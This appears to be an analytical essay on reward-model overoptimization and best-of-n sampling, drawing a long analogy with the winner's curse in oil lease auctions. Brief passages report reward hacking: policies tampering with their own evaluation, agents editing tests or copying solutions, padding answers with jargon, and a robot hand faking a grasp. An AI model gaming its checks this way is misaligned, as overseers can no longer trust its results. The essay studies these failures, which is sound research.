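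More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of labels.

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed a scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. As they increased the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-*n* sampling could reach grew very slowly, in line with the square root of log *M*. Increasing *M* from 1,000 to 10,000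 raises that square root by 0.41, and increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another 0.36.

Their theory also implies that the optimal KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, *M*. The evidence for the exact formula is mixed. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as √(log *M*), but √(log *M*) fitted better for the two larger proxies. *M* and √*M* fitted much worse in every case. For reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted a fixed pool of responses instead of training a policy, so nobody has yet shown that the law holds in real training.

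Later papers extended the 2022 work to other kinds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to study repeated rounds of labelling and training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-*n* formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall of true reward is better established than either exact formula.

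### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems allow a more direct test, because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used 10,000 responses to each problem, across 2,878 problem-model pairs, and scored every response with six recent reward models. To find the accuracy of best-of-*n* sampling, they drew *n* of the 10,000 responses, checked whether the one with the highest score was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

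If a perfect judge had picked from the same draws, accuracy would have risen quickly with *n*. With the real reward models, it often rose more slowly or levelled off, and sometimes rose and then fell. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so with enough draws the top score could belong to a wrong answer. All six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, so overoptimization is not confined to the small proxies of 2022.

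Training can go wrong much sooner than the 2022 curves suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on legal questions with known answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at that point was about 0.007, so an engineer relying on a KL limit borrowed from another project would have missed the drop. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had also become an average of 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

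Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the whole curve to one number. For each of 14 reward models they fitted the best-of-*n* formula to the proxy score and to the true reward, which they measured by a gold model or by the accuracy of the answers. They then calculated

degree of overoptimization = area between the two curves ÷ area under the true-reward curve.

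If the proxy score keeps rising in a straight line with slope 1, the degree of overoptimization for the invented best-of-*n* curve above is 0.68 up to *n* = 1,024, the largest number of draws they used. It would be zero if the curves coincided.

The name is slightly misleading because the measure mixes overstatement by the proxy score with actual decline in the true reward. If the true reward rose forever at half the rate of the proxy score, the measure would be 1, even though more optimization would never do any harm. It still explained more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did after reinforcement learning with the different reward models. Calculating it took over 500,000 scored responses for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a less demanding test that would predict it.

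### Do benchmark scores predict overoptimization?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses marked as better or worse. The score is the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the better response first. A high score may not mean that the reward model stays accurate when responses are optimized against it.

Kim and colleagues tried 16 ways of building such a test from the same mathematics problems. One followed RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, and paired human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4. Its scores explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in the degree of overoptimization, depending on the policy. The human solutions were much shorter than the machine-written answers, so a reward model with no ability to judge mathematics could score well by preferring short answers. A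 design that compared three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of models explained 84% to 94% of the variation. That range is probably too high, because this was the best of 16 designs tested on only 14 reward models. Still, it makes sense to use responses that are varied and similar in style, because a reward model used for selection will have to score many kinds of wrong answer.

Most other studies test whether a benchmark predicts the quality of the final policy, which is a slightly different question. Their results conflict. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-*n* gains in code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training. RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2*, was a better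 predictor. It uses new prompts and tests whether the reward model can pick the one good response out of four. Its scores tracked best-of-*n* results closely but were less informative about training, where results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy did not descend from the same base model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy with the resulting gain in gold score. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argued that ordinary accuracy counts some harmless errors, because if a bad response scores above a good one but below the policy's average, training will push the policy away from it anyway. A measure that ignored such errors usually predicted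 better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, had correlations of 0.26 with best-of-*n* results and 0.37 with training results. Two older tests in the same comparison had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

A more accurate judge can be worse to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better and used the verdicts to train story-writing policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate run,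 training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy worked better than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues also trained the reasoning and verdict-only judges differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

It makes sense that accuracy is a poorer guide to training than to best-of-*n* sampling, because best-of-*n* sampling picks from what the reference policy already writes, and a benchmark can include similar responses, while training moves the policy to responses that no benchmark contains. The weak best-of-*n* correlation in *Personalized RewardBench* doesn't fit this explanation. Overall, a benchmark seems good enough for discarding bad reward models, but not for deciding how hard to optimize against a good one.

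### Yardsticks compared with a drilled lease

A drilled lease is a good standard for judging estimates because the amount of oil under a tract does not depend on what anyone thought of it, although economists must still use uncertain prices and costs to convert the oil into dollars. A gold model's score is more like the estimate of a second geologist with better equipment. It is easy to compute for every candidate, including those that selection rejected. Comparing it with the proxy's score can show how the proxy fails to learn what the gold model's labels contain, but cannot reveal errors in the gold model itself.

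Raychev and colleagues were unusually open about this problem. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. Nobody knows how well it agrees with readers about stories from a heavily optimized policy. When one of their policies, trained by a verdict-only judge, reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model also gave only verdicts and came from the same family as the judges, so it may have shared their biases. A different, larger model compared stories from the two groups of policies and chose those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

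Human raters are the obvious alternative when the aim is to please people, but they are expensive and can judge only what they see. Their ratings, like a buyer's share price after a takeover bid, record opinions rather than outcomes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Raters had approved of how it looked, so asking more raters the same question would only have confirmed the error.

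Checking answers automatically is the closest equivalent to drilling a tract. A wrong answer is wrong however well it reads, and a computer can check thousands of answers in the time a person needs for one. But Shang and colleagues point out that automatic checks in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that code can pass a set of tests and still be faulty. The lease studies had a similar limitation, since they valued every undrilled tract at zero whether or not it held oil.

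A policy may also learn to tamper with the check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) studied this with a programming task in which the model can manipulate its own evaluation, and measured cheating as the gap between the training reward and the true reward. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to look for edited tests, copied solutions and similar tricks in 2,300 successful attempts at tasks with automatic checks. The judge flagged only 17, and selecting among candidate actions did not make such tricks significantly more common. This is reassuring about selection by a separate model, but it provides little evidence about policies trained for many rounds on the check itself.

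The larger limitation is that answer keys exist for only some tasks. A reward model that picks the right proof may still overrate flattering advice, and there is no answer key for advice that would reveal the error. Where an answer key does exist, engineers can check thousands of answers and see where accuracy starts to fall before choosing how hard to optimize. Oil companies could not do the equivalent, which would have been to drill a tract before buying the lease.

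## Where bidding and best-of-n sampling differ

An oil company that wins a lease after overestimating its value loses by overpaying, since a lower bid might have won the same lease. Best-of-*n* sampling has no price, so a user who gets a response scored ten points too high is worse off only if one of the other responses was better.

| | Common-value auction | Best-of-*n* sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates what | Many bidders estimate one object | One reward model scores many responses |
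| What the highest estimate decides | Who gets the object, and at what price | Which response the user gets |
| Harm from an inflated estimate | The winner overpays and the seller gains | The user may get a worse response and nobody gains |
| Effect of more candidates | The object is worth the same | The best response available gets better |
| Effect of an error that all the estimates share | Every bid moves, and so does the price | The choice stays the same |

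The more competitors a winning bidder beats, the more it is likely to have overestimated the value of what it won. Thaler quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell as saying that a company that wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill." The $20 million lease is worth the same whether four or sixteen companies bid, so the rise in the highest estimate from $30.3 million to $37.7 million is all error. In best-of-n sampling, however, sixteen responses usually include a better one than four do, so part of the rise in the top score reflects a better response.

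Shared errors do less harm in best-of-n sampling than in bidding. If sixteen companies rely on a survey that overstates the amount of oil, they all bid too much. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the same response is still chosen, because only errors that favour some responses over others harm selection. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a small example from Smith and Winkler with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always coincide, it is too high only half the time and the average overstatement is zero.

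### When all scores are equally noisy

Suppose that each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. True quality has variance *t* and the error has variance *s*, so scores have variance *t* + *s*. The covariance of quality and score is *t*, because the error is unrelated to quality. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, and with normal distributions that line is exact:

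average true quality at a given score = *t*/(*t* + *s*) × score.

Best-of-*n* sampling looks only at scores, so the same fraction applies to the winner. If *m* is the average highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen), then

winner's average score = *m* × √(*t* + *s*)

winner's average true quality = *m* × *t*/√(*t* + *s*).

The overstatement is the difference, *m* × *s*/√(*t* + *s*). Setting *t* to zero gives the lease auction, where all the candidates are worth the same and the whole of the winner's lead is error. With *t* = *s* = 1, half of it is real:

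| *n* | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best response drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With sixteen draws, the overstatement is 1.25, but a perfect judge would have found a response only 0.52 better than the one selected. The overstatement grows with *n*, but there is no overoptimization here because the quality of the response the user gets also grows.

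An engineer could correct the overstatement by subtracting 1.25 from every score or by halving every score. Either correction would make the winner's adjusted score right on average without changing which response wins. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states that best-of-*n* sampling depends on scores only through their ranks, so no adjustment that keeps the scores in order can affect it. The textbook rule of subtracting $10.3 million from each estimate also kept the order, but it saved the winning company money because the company would pay what it bid.

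The corrected score doesn't help choose among the sixteen answers, but it is still useful when a decision depends on how high the score is, such as whether an answer is good enough to send without a human check.

### When some scores are noisier than others

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker believed beforehand, and to choose by the result. With normal distributions,

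adjusted estimate = prior mean + *t*/(*t* + *s*) × (estimate − prior mean),

where *s* can now differ from one option to the next.

Suppose responses to a prompt have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, so *t* is 4. One response scores 8, but errors for responses of its kind have a standard deviation of 3, so *s* is 9. The fraction is 4/13 and the adjusted estimate is 5.92. Another response scores 7, and errors for its kind have a standard deviation of 1. The fraction is 4/5 and the adjusted estimate is 6.6, so the response with the lower score is the better choice.

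*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) presents the proof that this removes the average disappointment, and argues that it also improves the choice. For any set of scores, the rule picks the option with the highest expected value given those scores. Any other rule picks an option whose expected value is no higher, so it can't do better on average.

Both results depend on having the right prior and the right error sizes, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get them. In the example, the order of the two responses flips back if the first one's error is below about 1.87 instead of 3. A prior that is too wide also leaves some of the overstatement in place, because it shrinks the estimates too little. An ordinary reward model returns a single number with no error estimate, so an engineer who wants to use this remedy first needs a way to estimate each score's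 reliability.

### When the top scores belong to bad responses

So far, a higher score has always predicted higher true quality, though by less than the score suggested. For overoptimization to occur, some higher scores must predict lower quality. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses get a score of 4 but have a true quality of −2, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model scores far too highly. The other 99% have accurate scores, which follow a standard normal distribution.

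An accurately scored response beats 4 only about once in 32,000 draws, so a bad response wins nearly every time one turns up. Ignoring the rare exceptions, the winner's average true quality is

0.99ⁿ × *m* − 2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

with *m* as before.

| *n* | Chance of drawing a bad response | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.10 | 1.21 |
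| 64 | 47% | 3.13 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 3.91 | −1.6 |

The selected response's true quality peaks at about 1.22 with 13 draws. With around 80, it is no better than a response drawn at random, although its score is far higher.

The size of the overstatement does not reveal this decline in quality. With sixteen draws, the overstatement is 0.89, less than the 1.25 of the normal case, yet quality has already passed its peak here, while in the normal case it keeps rising indefinitely. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the decline either. This reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, because only 2% of pairs contain one bad response and one accurately scored response.

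Subtracting a constant from the scores or shrinking them all equally would again not change which response wins. Stopping at 13 draws would avoid the decline. Better still, an engineer who knew that responses scoring exactly 4 had a quality of −2 could rank them last, and the winner of 64 draws would then have an average quality of about 2.3.

Gui and colleagues proved more generally that best-of-*n* sampling can get worse with more draws only if average true quality falls somewhere as the score rises. The result of *n* draws depends mainly on roughly the top 1/*n* of all possible responses, ranked by score. A fault in the top 1% therefore has little effect with four draws, but with 64 the selected response comes from that 1% about half the time.

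The curve may also turn more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows, but this holds only if a response's true reward changes direction at most once as its score rises. If the example also included a one-in-10,000 response that scores 5 and is worth 10, true reward would rise, fall, and start to rise again after a few hundred draws. An engineer who stops at the first decline is therefore assuming that the curve turns only once.

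With right and wrong answers, the same thing can happen without any special class of bad responses. Yano and colleagues, who found that the scores of wrong answers often vary more, worked out roughly how many draws it takes. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions and right answers score higher on average, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

*n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

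If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the danger begins at about 7 draws. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it begins at about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how common right answers are, but it shows that a small change in the spread of the scores can raise this number from a handful to thousands.

In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, normally distributed errors that were larger for worse responses made best-of-*n* sampling perform worse than random choice. In one setting where performance fell with more draws, ranking accuracy was still 83%. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy can be high despite overoptimization, since a benchmark averages over comparisons that rarely involve the highest scores.

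In practice, the declines can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and used an openly available reward model to select among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Gui and colleagues found much less trouble across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with only a few failures, all in code generation. But they had only 32 responses to each prompt, too few to show much about what the top one in 500 responses look like. Their results support moderate sampling with those reward models more than they support unlimited sampling.

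### Errors with heavy tails

Independent errors can also make the highest scores uninformative if very large errors are common enough. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, plus an error drawn from the same distribution for both. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong, so it is evidence of a right answer only to the extent that errors of 9 are more common than errors of 10.

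| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-*t* errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right when errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, or a Student-*t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. As normal errors grow, each additional unit makes them rarer by a larger factor, so a very high score is almost proof of a right answer. For Laplace errors this factor is constant, and raising the score above 1 adds no further evidence. The *t* distribution has a heavy tail, meaning its probabilities fall more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is nearly uninformative.

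Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a result of this kind for keeping only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of what remains returns to that of an unselected response. The theorem has several conditions:

- The error is independent of true quality.
- True quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If the sum of two such errors is enormous, it is almost certainly because one of them is.
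- Very high true quality is much rarer than an equally large error. The ratio of the two probabilities must go to zero even after multiplying it by some power of the threshold greater than one.

By contrast, their companion theorem shows that selecting on ever higher scores gives ever higher true quality if the error is independent of true quality and has a tail that falls faster than any exponential, and true quality has no upper limit.

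Under independence, even the heavy-tailed case only wastes the effort of selection, because quality returns to the average but does not fall below it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post about this work, explains that the work assumes independence to show that bad outcomes are possible even under that assumption.

The effect may also appear only at a very large *n*. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 draws with *t*-distributed errors. True reward rose and then fell in every setting with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually come back down.

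Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and so did one reward model's scores of random token strings. The other reward model's scores of random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores, in case sampling had missed them. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, more than that of best-of-*n* sampling with a million draws. That policy would gain only about 0.02 in average score. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they could not search every possible string.

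If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured could not have occurred. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the errors depend on quality, so that whatever makes a response overrated also tends to make it bad. The 1% of bad responses above are an extreme case of this. Kwa and colleagues also mention other explanations, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones they tested, but dependence seems the likelier cause. Models that learn to pad their answers with jargon fit this explanation well.

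Errors that depend on quality can do damage even when scores are right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and only responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with variance 4. Nearly all of the highest scores then belong to these mediocre responses. As the score rises, average quality approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because the responses closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. With either value, average quality no longer grows without limit.

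Heavy tails are more dangerous in policy training, because training can raise the probability of a rare response by any factor. Suppose the chance that a response scores above *x* is 1/*x*³, so a score above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that raises this chance to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00003. If scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5.

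A KL penalty may do little to restrain a policy that scores well by occasionally producing a wildly overrated response and otherwise writes as it did before training. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist but did not prove that training finds them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out.

Best-of-*n* sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most *n*, so a one-in-a-billion response is still extremely rare with sixteen draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws like the one above, the score that best-of-*n* sampling can reach grows no faster than a power of log *n*.

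### A test for corrections

A correction can improve selection only if it changes the ranking of the candidates, the amount of search, or the estimator that produces the scores. Smith and Winkler's adjustment changes the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others, but it doesn't affect the choice when all the candidates have the same prior and error size. Drawing fewer responses reduces the amount of search, and training the reward model on more comparisons changes the estimator.

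The test applies slightly differently to policy training. Subtracting the same number from every score still has no effect, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. But halving every score, which has no effect in best-of-*n* sampling, has the same effect in training as doubling β. It keeps the policy closer to the reference policy and so reduces the amount of search.

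In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make a similar distinction for rules that choose treatments for individual people. Statisticians have several ways to correct the exaggerated benefit of a treatment rule that looked best in the data. Bastani and colleagues point out that these corrections change only the estimate, so they do not help find a better rule if the chosen one is ineffective. Their method changes the choice by also favouring rules whose benefit a later statistical test is likely to confirm.

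A correction can pass the test and still make results worse. Adding random numbers to the scores would change the ranking for the worse. Cutting *n* from 16 to 4 would avoid some bad responses in the 1% example but lower true quality from 1.21 to 0.91.

If every bidder shades its bid by the same amount, the same company wins. Likewise, subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score in best-of-*n* sampling would not change which candidate is selected. But a rational bidder shades more when its estimate is less certain, and discounts that vary between candidates can change the selection. The useful part of the auction evidence may therefore be how bidders decide the size of the discount.

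## How much bidders shade their bids

A rational bidder bids below its estimate both to correct for the estimation error that arises because the winner usually has the highest estimate, and to leave a profit. For the $20 million lease with four bidders, the correction is $10.3 million, and a company that subtracts only that much will break even. The profit portion has no counterpart in best-of-*n* sampling, so an engineer who borrows a discount from an auction needs to know how much of it was for profit.

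### The discount in a laboratory auction

Kagel and Dan Levin designed a common-value auction for laboratory experiments that is simple enough to separate the two parts exactly. The experimenter picks the object's value at random from a wide range, with every value equally likely, and gives each bidder a private signal. The signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value. Bidders know ε and the range.

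Suppose values run from $50 to $250, ε is $30, and a bidder's signal is $150. The object is then worth between $120 and $180, and $150 on average. Winning changes that average. The signals of *n* bidders divide the $60 interval around the true value into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equally wide on average. With four bidders the gaps average $12, so the highest signal lies about $12 below the top of the interval, which is $18 above the true value. With seven bidders the gaps average $7.50, and the highest signal is $22.50 too high. In general,

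expected value given the highest signal = signal − ε × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

A bidder with a signal of $150 should therefore expect the object to be worth $132 if that signal is the highest of four, and $127.50 if it is the highest of seven. Bidding these amounts would earn nothing on average, so the bidder should go lower. How much lower depends on what the others do. Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder can gain by deviating alone. For signals well inside the range, the equilibrium bid is very nearly

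signal − ε,

or $120 here, whether there are four bidders or seven.

This figure follows from the condition that Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter tested on oil leases: at the best bid, the object's value in a tie equals the bid plus *G* ÷ *g*. If all four bidders subtract the same amount from their signals, each is equally likely to win, so *G*, the chance of winning, is 1/4. The density of the highest rival bid, *g*, is 1/60 per dollar, so *G* ÷ *g* is $15. When two of the four tie for the highest signal at $150, the object is worth $135 on average, a little more than $132 because one rival was just as optimistic. The best bid is therefore $135 − $15 = $120. With seven bidders, the value in a tie falls to $128.57 and *G* ÷ *g* falls to $8.57, so the best bid is again $120.

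| Signal of $150, ε = $30 | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for having the highest signal | $18.00 | $22.50 |
| Further reduction for profit | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| Equilibrium bid | $120.00 | $120.00 |
| Bid that ignores selection | $135.00 | $141.43 |
| Average result of that bid for the winner | −$3.00 | −$13.93 |

The last two rows are for naive bidders like those in the oil lease tests, who ignore what winning implies and shade only for profit, by *G* ÷ *g*. This mistake costs them little against three rivals, because their profit margin nearly covers the missing allowance. It costs them much more against six, because they have cut their margin to stay competitive while the allowance they ignore has grown. In experiments that Kagel reports, people who had taken part in at least one earlier such experiment also bid higher when they faced more rivals.

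The exact equilibrium bid includes one more term, which is added to signal − ε:

2ε/(*n* + 1) × exp[−*n* × (signal − lowest possible value − ε)/(2ε)].

The exponential term in the bid function adds 11 cents at a signal of $150 when there are four bidders, and practically nothing when there are seven. It has a larger effect nearer the bottom of the range. A bidder with a signal of $100 should bid $73.16 when there are four bidders and $70.73 when there are seven.

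### Why more rivals can call for a lower bid

Thaler describes two opposing effects of adding rivals. A bidder has to bid more aggressively to win, but winning is also stronger evidence of an overestimate, which is a reason to bid less. Only the first effect exists in a pure private-value auction. In the laboratory auction the two almost cancel, a result specific to its uniformly distributed errors.

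The lease example has normal errors, and there the balance shifts as the number of bidders grows. Suppose that every company follows the same rule and has no prior idea of what leases are worth. The condition for the best bid then gives

total discount = σ × (*m* + *v*/*m*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The first term is the allowance for selection and the second is the profit margin. With σ at $10 million, the discounts are as follows.

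| Bidders | Allowance for selection ($ million) | Profit margin ($ million) | Total discount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 16.4 |
| 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 19.3 |

A third bidder makes everyone bid higher, a fourth makes almost no difference, and from the fifth on each company should bid less. This fits Kagel's advice in AAPG Explorer to shade bids a little more once a petroleum auction has more than two or three bidders. The government still gains from competition in this example. The lease sells for $18.3 million on average with sixteen bidders and $15.2 million with four, because the highest of sixteen estimates is so much higher than the highest of four.

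As the number of bidders grows, the makeup of the discount changes much more than its size. The share that corrects for selection rises from about one third with two bidders to over nine tenths with sixteen, and the rest is profit margin. An engineer who knew only that bidders took $15 million to $19 million off their estimates could tell little about how large the overstatement was.

Both parts are proportional to σ, so companies whose estimates are all twice as uncertain should take off twice as much. People seem to find this hard to do by instinct. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson had business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips and give a range they were 90% sure contained the value. By Kagel's account, students whose range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less. In the laboratory auction above, a 90% range is 1.8ε wide, so an extra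 dollar of width should lower the bid by about 56 cents. The students' adjustment was almost twenty times smaller, though the comparison is rough because a student's stated confidence may have little to do with the student's actual error.

### How Atlantic Richfield set its bids

Subtracting a fixed sum makes little sense if errors are larger for larger deposits. With σ at $20 million, a company that followed the formula would not bid at all on a deposit it estimated at $25 million. Capen, Clapp and Campbell instead bid a fraction of the estimate, which suits errors that are proportional to value.

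In its first attempt at a discount, their employer borrowed from Lawrence Friedman, whose 1956 article was the first to apply operations research to bidding. Friedman chose the bid that maximizes the product of the probability of winning and the profit from winning. Sugrue (1977), in *The design and evaluation of three competitive bidding models*, notes that Friedman allowed for error in a contractor's cost estimate but treated the expected cost as the same whatever the bid. This leaves out selection, so the calculation yields only the profit margin.

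Atlantic's researchers did not know that other departments were also making corrections. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the geologists lowered their estimated chances of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and Campbell had already hedged by about 30%. Together, these corrections made the bids so low that the company bought nothing. Each adjustment may have been reasonable alone, but nobody had made sure that the company corrected for the same error only once.

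Campbell and Clapp then built a simulation that accounted for selection directly. As Sugrue describes the model, each company's estimate of a tract is a random variable, and each company bids some fraction of its estimate. The winner has therefore usually overestimated the tract's value, and the simulation counts that error against the winner's profit. Each run simulated 20,000 sales. Randall (1990), in *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, quotes the purpose of the published version, which was to calculate a company's expected profit from its own bid fraction, its opponents' fractions and the number of opponents. The company could then pick the fraction with the highest expected profit.

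The resulting rule was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, and to vary the fraction with the competition and the uncertainty. The spread of real bids makes such a low fraction plausible. Thaler reports their finding that the highest bid from a serious competitor was commonly five to ten times the lowest. If companies bid similar fractions of their estimates, and the true value was the geometric mean of the highest and lowest estimates, the highest estimate was √5 to √10 times the true value. To break even, a winner would then have had to bid 45% to 32% of its estimate. Some of the spread must have come from differences in strategy, so the discount needed was probably smaller than these figures imply.

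Arco used the method from 1967 until its merger with BP more than thirty years later. Capen recalled that it saved about $300 million in a single sale. His proof was that the company could predict fairly well how many leases it would buy and how much it would spend. Those predictions test the model's assumptions about rival bids, but testing whether 30% was the right allowance for overestimating the oil would require comparing estimates with what the wells produced.

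The older kind of calculation is still in use. In *Winner's curse*, Walls applies what he calls the traditional method to a block in the Gulf of Mexico with an estimated value of $30 million. The method estimates the chance of winning at each price from past winning bids in the area, and it gives a best bid of $4.2 million. (Exxon won the block in 2017 with $5.3 million, against a single rival at $3.2 million.) The $4.2 million bid is 86% below the estimate, but the entire discount is profit margin, because the calculation values the block at $30 million whether or not the company wins. If winning implied that the block was worth only half the estimate, the method should start from $15 million and would recommend a lower bid.

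Arco's model took the rivals' bid fractions as given, so it didn't address what happens when the rivals use the same model. Michael Rothkopf's *A Model of Rational Competitive Bidding* (1969) did so by solving for equilibrium bids, which depend on how many bidders there are and how accurately they estimate. Sugrue objected that a single spiteful or ignorant competitor makes such a solution useless. A company preparing a real bid may well be better served by a forecast of how its actual rivals behave. Equilibrium has been more useful to economists, who need a way to infer bidders' unobserved estimates from their bids.

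### Inferring the discount from bids

Athey and Haile (2006) explain in *Empirical Models of Auctions* that, in equilibrium, each bidder responds optimally to how the others bid, which can be seen in the records of past auctions. Adding *G* ÷ *g* to a company's bid therefore gives what the company must have thought the object would be worth if it tied for the highest bid.

The method assumes that bidders maximize expected profit and know how their rivals tend to bid. It also recovers only *G* ÷ *g*, the part of the discount that bidders take in order to pay less. The allowance for selection remains in the inferred value. To detect it, economists compare auctions with different numbers of bidders. The inferred value does not depend on the number of rivals if values are private, but falls as rivals are added if values are common. In the laboratory auction, it falls from $135 with four bidders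 to $128.57 with seven.

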